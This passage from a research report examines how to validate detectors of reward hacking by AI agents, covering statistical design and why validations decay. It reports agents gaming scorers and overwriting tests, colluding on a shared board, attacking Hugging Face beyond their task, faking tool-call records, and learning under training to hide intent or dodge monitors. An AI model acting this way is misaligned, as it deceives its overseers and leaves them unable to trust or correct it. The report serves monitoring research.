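The last comparison is calibration, or whether a detector's probabilities are right. If a detector gives many sessions a 70% chance of containing a hack, about 70% of them should contain one. Calibration depends on prevalence, the share of sessions that contain hacks. If a score of 70% is correct when half the sessions contain hacks, the same score corresponds to only about a 4.5% chance when 2% do, so the researchers have to adjust for prevalence before judging the detector.

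Training can improve how well a detector ranks transcripts while making its probabilities less accurate. In the fine-tuning experiment by Quan and colleagues, average AUROC on unseen sources rose from 0.859 to 0.895, but the average squared error in probability also rose, from 0.180 to 0.190. Another error measure, which gives more weight to confident mistakes, more than doubled.

### How many detectors?

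To find the confidence interval for a correlation r across detectors, researchers usually convert it to

z = ½ log((1 + r) / (1 − r)),

add and subtract 1.96 / √(n − 3), where n is the number of detectors, and convert the two limits back. For an observed correlation of 0.8, this gives:

| Detectors | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|
| 6 | −0.03 to 0.98 |
| 20 | 0.55 to 0.92 |
| 50 | 0.67 to 0.88 |

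With six detectors, even a correlation of 0.8 is compatible with no relationship. A single detector can also change the correlation greatly. In the results from Quan and colleagues, AUROCs on MALT and TRACE correlate only 0.19 with AUROCs on the other four sources across the five detectors with complete results, but 0.97 when GPT-5 Nano is excluded. Neither figure is a good guide to the correlation among other detectors.

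The calculation also assumes that the detectors are independent, but detectors that run the same model with different prompts are not. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) reports on 14 prompted configurations, three of which were repeated on eight other models. If a study makes 20 detectors from five models, and the four detectors from each model behave almost identically, the study provides little more information than one with five detectors. The interval for a correlation of 0.8 would then be about −0.28 to 0.99.

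Researchers can allow for this by treating each model family as a unit when they calculate the interval. They can also leave out one family at a time and check whether the benchmark predicts how well that family's detectors do. Adding a new family usually helps more than adding another prompt.

### How many natural hacks?

Measurement error makes the observed correlation smaller than the true one. A score's reliability is the share of its variation that comes from real differences between detectors instead of chance. The expected correlation is

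observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of benchmark score × reliability of natural score).

If benchmark scores have a reliability of 0.9 and detection scores on natural data have a reliability of 0.6, a true correlation of 0.8 would appear as about 0.59. A researcher who ignored this could reject a good benchmark because the natural data were noisy.

The reliability of the natural score rises with the number of hacks. Suppose the detectors' real true positive rates average 70%, with a standard deviation of 8 points. With 50 hacks, chance adds an error of about 6.5 points to each measured rate, so the reliability is 8² / (8² + 6.5²), or about 0.6. The 41 natural cases that Li and colleagues collected would give about 0.56, and 200 cases would give 0.86. The true reliability would probably be somewhat higher, because all the detectors read the same hacks, and an unusually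 hard sample would lower all their rates together.

A study needs many hacks to measure each detector precisely, and many detectors to predict how a new one would perform. A study with 1,000 hacks and six detectors would measure those six well but provide little evidence about a seventh. If it had 50 detectors but only 20 hacks, its measurements would be too imprecise to distinguish the detectors reliably.

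### When all the detectors are strong

A correlation also shrinks when the detectors have similar scores. If r is the correlation across all detectors, and u is the standard deviation of benchmark scores among the strong ones divided by that among all of them, the expected correlation among the strong ones is

r × u / √(1 − r² + r² × u²).

If benchmark scores and real detection correlate at 0.8 across all detectors, and the strong detectors' benchmark scores are half as spread out as the whole group's, the correlation among the strong detectors would be about 0.55. At a quarter of the spread, it would be about 0.32. These figures assume that the relationship is linear and that real detection varies equally around the line at every benchmark score.

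The three best detectors in the evaluation by Quan and colleagues had AUROCs between 0.960 and 0.962. Even a benchmark that predicted well across all six detectors could hardly help a laboratory choose among the top three. A study could also get a high correlation by including a few very weak detectors that nobody would use. The study should therefore report a separate correlation for the detectors a laboratory would consider using.

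Natural scores can be too close together as well. *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested conventional detectors of AI-generated video that scored AUROCs of 0.68 to 0.99 on public benchmarks. On a new benchmark of crisis videos, they averaged between 0.44 and 0.57, and their order changed with the software that made the videos. When every detector is close to chance, finding the best one has little practical value.

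### Does the benchmark add anything to general capability?

A benchmark could predict real detection simply because it reflects general capability. Sheahan and Carroll faced this problem when comparing two rankings of 11 models by how well they behaved, one from replayed WildChat conversations and one from Petri, a tool that creates synthetic audits. The rank correlation was 0.973. They suggest that Petri may capture the serious misalignment it targets and that WildChat may predict that misalignment, but they also say both rankings may mostly reflect general quality.

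A study of detectors can test this by giving each underlying model a general capability score, such as its average on unrelated benchmarks. Suppose the correlations are:

| | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Hack benchmark and natural detection | 0.80 |
| Capability and natural detection | 0.75 |
| Hack benchmark and capability | 0.90 |

The correlation between the hack benchmark and natural detection after accounting for capability is

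(0.80 − 0.75 × 0.90) / √((1 − 0.75²) × (1 − 0.90²)) = 0.43.

Capability alone explains 56% of the variation in natural detection, and adding the benchmark raises this to 64%. So a benchmark that correlates strongly with natural detection might add only a little to what laboratories already know.

With 20 detectors, the interval for the remaining correlation of 0.43 runs from about −0.03 to 0.74, so the study couldn't establish that the benchmark adds anything. With 40, it runs from 0.14 to 0.66. This comparison may therefore need about twice as many detectors as a simple correlation does.

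### Picking a detector and predicting its misses

A benchmark can be right about which detector is better and badly wrong about how many hacks it will miss. Suppose three detectors have these true positive rates, and 200 hacks occur in real use:

| Detector | On the benchmark | On natural hacks | Predicted misses | Actual misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 60% | 10 | 80 |
| B | 85% | 45% | 30 | 110 |
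| C | 75% | 30% | 50 | 140 |

The benchmark ranks all three correctly, so a laboratory that used it would choose A. But if the laboratory also relied on A's benchmark rate, it would expect A to miss 10 hacks, when A would actually miss 80.

If the gap is consistent, researchers can use the study's results to correct the benchmark rates of later detectors. In this example, the natural rate is always 1.5 times the benchmark rate minus 82.5 points, so a detector that catches 80% of hacks on the benchmark should catch about 37.5% of natural hacks. A correction based on only three cases can be very unreliable, though. Williams and colleagues used three earlier models to convert results on challenging prompts into real rates. For advice on non-violent wrongdoing, they predicted 0.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 11.4.

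The researchers should decide in advance what results would count for or against each claim. The limits below are suggestions, and a laboratory with more at stake might choose stricter ones.

| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| The benchmark picks good detectors | Among realistic choices, the whole interval for the rank correlation is above 0.5, and the top choice catches nearly as many natural hacks as the best detector | The whole interval is below 0.5, or the top choice catches far fewer |
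| The benchmark adds to general capability | It improves predictions for model families left out of the analysis | It makes no difference, and the interval rules out a useful improvement |
| The benchmark's rates hold in real use | For nearly all detectors, the true positive rate is within 10 points and the false positive rate within a factor of two | Most detectors fall outside these limits |

A study of only six detectors would leave a confidence interval too wide to validate or refute the benchmark, even if it found a correlation as high as 0.8 or as low as 0.2.

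A clear result from one company would apply only to that company's kinds of task and agent. A second company could repeat the study with the same frozen detectors, which would take less work because the benchmark scores already exist. If the detectors ranked the same at both companies but their detection rates differed, other users could rely on the benchmark to choose a detector, but they would have to measure how often it misses hacks in their own sessions.

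## How long does a validation hold once models and detectors change?

A validation study of this kind would take months, and by the end the company might be using a newer agent. Researchers can keep the detectors unchanged during the study, but they can't stop the hacks from changing. A benchmark can stop predicting how well detectors catch real hacks when agents hack in new ways, their transcripts reveal less, developers train agents against the detector, or the benchmark enters a detector's training data.

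### Hacks that span many transcripts

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to attack a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a secret string. An estimated 30% to 40% of the tasks are impossible. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from each other, but *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared message board. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to learn how the benchmark's scorer worked so they could fool it.

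A benchmark that scores one transcript at a time can't represent reward hacking spread across several agents. One agent posted working login details, and a different one later ran its own code on Hugging Face's servers. Other agents tried to disable the program they had to attack because the result could help the rest cheat, even though this would almost certainly make them fail their own task. Such a run earns no reward, so it counts as clean if the label depends on whether the run raised its own score, even though it was part of a large effort to hack the scorer.

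The 700 transcripts also aren't independent cases, because the agents shared their methods. A detector that recognised one method could catch hundreds of transcripts at once. If a detector flagged 630 of them, its true positive rate would be 90%, but the usual margin of error of about two points would be too small for predicting how it would do on the next incident, because for that purpose the transcripts are closer to a single case.

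At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts contained faked tool calls, because agents had found a way to run one command while the transcript showed another. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" appeared to return "SPOOFTEST". Wijk and colleagues found only small, obvious tests of the technique, and the agents' preparations were still visible, but subtler cases could have gone unnoticed. A detector's benchmark score is little guide to how well it works on transcripts that the agent has altered.

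The message board gave the investigators a record of the incident that didn't depend on any detector, which is rare for natural hacks. They picked 100 messages at random and looked for the command that had written each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

Much smaller changes to a model can also alter its hacks. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained versions of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b to follow a written constitution that forbade gaming evaluations. They then trained the original and these versions on coding tasks that rewarded hacking, and all of them learned to hack. On the same benchmark, a monitor that couldn't see the models' reasoning caught 86% of hacks by the original model but only 61% of hacks by the constitution-trained versions, mostly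 because the models hacked different tasks.

### Reasoning that reveals less

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* reported that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's tests, a monitor model answered a question about what the tested model had done, such as whether it had tried to hack a reward. Monitors that saw the tested model's reasoning, with or without its actions, generally did worse on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol, while monitors that saw only actions did better.

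Most of the loss occurred because Astra wrote shorter reasoning, and sometimes almost none. The gap narrowed when OpenAI compared longer passages of reasoning of equal length. Astra's wording also contributed. On coding tasks designed to be impossible without cheating, it often described its workaround as ordinary modular code, while GPT-5.6 Sol was more likely to write that it was bypassing the constraint.

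Suppose a detector catches 90% of the hacks that an agent mentions in its reasoning and 40% of those it doesn't mention. On a benchmark whose agents mention 90% of their hacks, the detector's true positive rate is 85%. For a new agent that mentions only 30%, the rate falls to 55%, even if the hacked actions are the same. The drop in Terminal Wrench when commentary was missing suggests that a loss of this size is possible.

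Less revealing reasoning can also make an agent seem better behaved. OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra. Its monitor, which judged the models by their reasoning, flagged 73 severe cases for GPT-5.6 Sol and 34 for Astra, a fall of 53%. If the monitor raised no false alarms and caught 80% of GPT-5.6 Sol's severe cases but 60% of Astra's, the real fall would be 38%. With the same assumptions about false alarms and GPT-5.6 Sol, there would be no improvement if the monitor caught only 37% of Astra's cases. That seems unlikely, since Astra also did better on a test of actions, in which GPT-5.6 Sol attacked an off-limits service in 55.4% of runs and Astra never did.

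OpenAI is still investigating why Astra has become better at controlling what its reasoning reveals. The company is fairly confident that it didn't put significant direct pressure on the reasoning during training, and that Astra's architecture isn't responsible. Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts were nevertheless alarmed by Astra's use of looped Transformers, a design that passes data through the same layers repeatedly. They feared that other companies would extend the technique until nobody could read a model's reasoning. A detector that relies on reading the reasoning could then lose most of its value, even if the detector hadn't changed.

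### Training against the detector

When developers penalise the runs that a detector flags, training favours the hacks the detector misses, so its true positive rate can fall even if the detector doesn't change.

Suppose an agent produces 80 plain hacks, of which the detector catches 95%, and 20 disguised hacks, of which it catches 30%. The second row of the table shows the case where training removes each kind in proportion to how often the detector catches it. In the third, the agent also learns 40 new disguised hacks, because these usually still earn the reward.

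| | Plain hacks | Disguised hacks | Hacks flagged | True positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80 | 20 | 82 | 82% |
| After training | 4 | 14 | 8 | 44% |
| After training, with new disguised hacks | 4 | 54 | 20 | 34% |

For each kind of hack, the detector catches the same share in every row, so it would still score 82% on a benchmark with the original mix. Counting only flagged hacks also overstates the improvement. In the last row, flagged hacks have fallen by 76%, but total hacks have fallen by only 42%.

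Baker and colleagues published the best-known early evidence in March 2025. According to Khursheed and colleagues' summary, monitoring a model's reasoning caught far more reward hacking than monitoring its actions alone, but models trained against the monitor learned to hide their intent.

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, studied which monitors keep working during training. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on programming problems where it could overwrite the tests, and penalised it when a monitor flagged an answer. In most runs it still learned to hack. With a language model as judge, 29% of the hacks had an explanation after the code, compared with 5% without a judge. These explanations were only very weakly correlated with the judge's mistakes (−0.03), so they can't explain much of the failure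 by themselves.

Four judges scored about the same on a fixed set of answers before training. After the model trained against one of them, that judge's accuracy fell by 43%, and the other three judges' accuracy fell by 30% to 34%. Keeping a detector out of training therefore protects it only partially if developers train against a similar one.

A monitor's accuracy before training was a poor guide to how well it suppressed hacking, because accuracy doesn't show whether the monitor's errors follow a pattern. Wong and colleagues simulated monitors by flipping correct labels at random. The simulated monitors with 70% or 90% accuracy suppressed hacking at least as well as real monitors of equal or higher accuracy. Random errors are no more likely for one kind of hack than another, so the model being trained has no pattern to exploit.

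A monitor's score may not show that the monitor has failed. Zhou and Tao (2026), in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, trained models against two monitors. Both monitors estimated how early in its reasoning a model settled on its answer, because hardcoded answers tended to appear early. In all six runs the median score ended at zero, but the share of hacked answers ranged from 9% to 94%. In the runs with the most hacking, the models opened with generic text that delayed the hack until after the point of measurement. Zhou and Tao could tell these runs from the others only by running tests that were not used in the reward.

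### When the benchmark leaks

Published transcripts and lists of hacks can enter the training data of a detector or its underlying language model. The detector may recognise particular transcripts or the style of the model that wrote them, which would raise its score without improving its detection of natural hacks. Quan and colleagues' fine-tuned detector, for example, did much better on sources it had trained on than on others.

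Publication can also affect how agents behave. The agents in the Hugging Face incident had read the ExploitGym paper and wrongly concluded that a scorer would check their transcripts for cheating, so they tried to fake their records.

Evaluators can test for leakage with items from a source not used in training, or with items written after training ended. OpenAI did both when it tested Astra's own behaviour. Half the prompts in its fixed tests of resistance to misuse came from an attacking model that had supplied no training data, and it built several of its alignment tests after training. Testing a detector on a held-out source shows whether its high score depends on sources it saw in training. New items from one of those sources show whether the score depends on having seen the specific items.

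Fresh items may be harder, so a lower score on them doesn't prove leakage. Suppose a new detector catches 92% of the hacks in a published benchmark and 80% in a fresh version, while an older detector, trained before the benchmark appeared, catches 84% and 79%. The fresh hacks seem to be about five points harder, so leakage might explain the other seven points of the new detector's drop. If errors are unrelated, the margin of error on those seven points is about nine points with 250 hacks in each version and about 4.5 with 1,000.

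### What a dated claim would contain

Because of these changes, a claim about a detector should state when and under what conditions it was true. An invented example might read:

*In June and July 2026, version 3 of the detector read full transcripts, including reasoning, and caught 140 of 200 natural hacks (70%, with a 95% confidence interval of 63% to 76%). The hacks came from two named agents in one company's coding sessions. Neither agent had trained against this detector or a similar one.*

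The claim should also state the definition of a hack, the benchmark's version and the detector's full set-up. One monitor that Zhou and Tao tested, a probe, had an AUROC of 0.775 when it read the model's activations at the end of the code. During training, the software took the activations from a later point, after an added exchange about whether the model had answered truthfully, so the validation no longer applied even though the probe was unchanged. The probe's score was close to zero from the start, and more than 95% of answers were hacks by the end of all three runs.

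Benchmarks also change. Within three weeks of publishing Astra's results, OpenAI updated some of its alignment tests and corrected health scores that came from a misconfigured evaluation.

The developer should decide in advance which events require a new check:

| Event | What to check again |
|---|---|
| A new agent, or more training of the current one | Detection of that agent's natural hacks |
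| Shorter, hidden or missing reasoning | Detection with and without reasoning |
| Training against this detector or a similar one | Detection of hacks found by other means, such as hidden tests |
| A new way for agents to share messages or files | Whether labels and detectors can deal with groups of transcripts |
| A new detector model, prompt, threshold or reading position | Benchmark scores, then results on live sessions |
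| Signs that the benchmark is in training data | Scores on fresh items and a held-out source |

Some triggers for revalidation need a numerical threshold. OpenAI says it won't let monitorability fall further past a certain limit unless it has new ways to show that good behaviour carries over to new situations, but the system card doesn't state the limit. A developer could instead commit to revalidating if, for example, an agent's median reasoning length falls by a third.

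A small ongoing audit can catch changes that no listed event predicts. Suppose a company plants 50 hacks in its live traffic each month and investigates whenever the detector misses 14 or more. If the detector still catches 85% of planted hacks on average, chance alone will trigger an investigation in about 1% of months. If the rate falls to 60%, the company has a 97% chance of noticing within a month.

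That audit could miss the decline in the two-type example, where the detector caught each kind of hack as often as before and only the mix of hacks changed. The company therefore also needs to run hidden tests on a random sample of sessions where it can, and have people read some of the sessions that the detector didn't flag. Missed hacks are rare in such samples, so the company would have to combine several months' results.

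### Could the ranking last longer than the rates?

A developer who only has to choose a detector might hope that detectors will still rank in the same order, even if a new agent's hacks are harder for all of them to catch.

The experiment by Wong and colleagues gives this limited support, since the three judges not used in training lost similar amounts of accuracy. But the judge used in training lost the most, so a developer who trains against the top-ranked detector could lower its rank. More capable judges also lost less accuracy when models trained against them, although all four had scored about the same beforehand, so in this small comparison general capability predicted the loss better than the benchmark scores did.

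Other results suggest that rankings can change. Of the three monitors Zhou and Tao used in training, the probe had the highest AUROC beforehand but then did worst, though the change in reading position makes this a poor test of the ranking. In OpenAI's standard tests, monitors given reasoning did much better than monitors given only actions. But when OpenAI told models to carry out sabotage and hide it, monitors given actions did much better than those given only reasoning.

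The ranking of detectors is most likely to change when they rely on different evidence. In the earlier example, the detector that depended on reasoning caught 85% of hacks at first, but only 55% once the agent stopped mentioning most of them. A detector that reads only actions and catches 70% in both cases would move from 15 points behind to 15 points ahead.

None of these studies tested whether the same detectors keep their ranking on natural hacks across several generations of agents. A company that had kept unchanged copies of the detectors from an earlier validation study could test this by running all of them on each new agent's confirmed hacks, including those found by hidden tests and by reading random samples.
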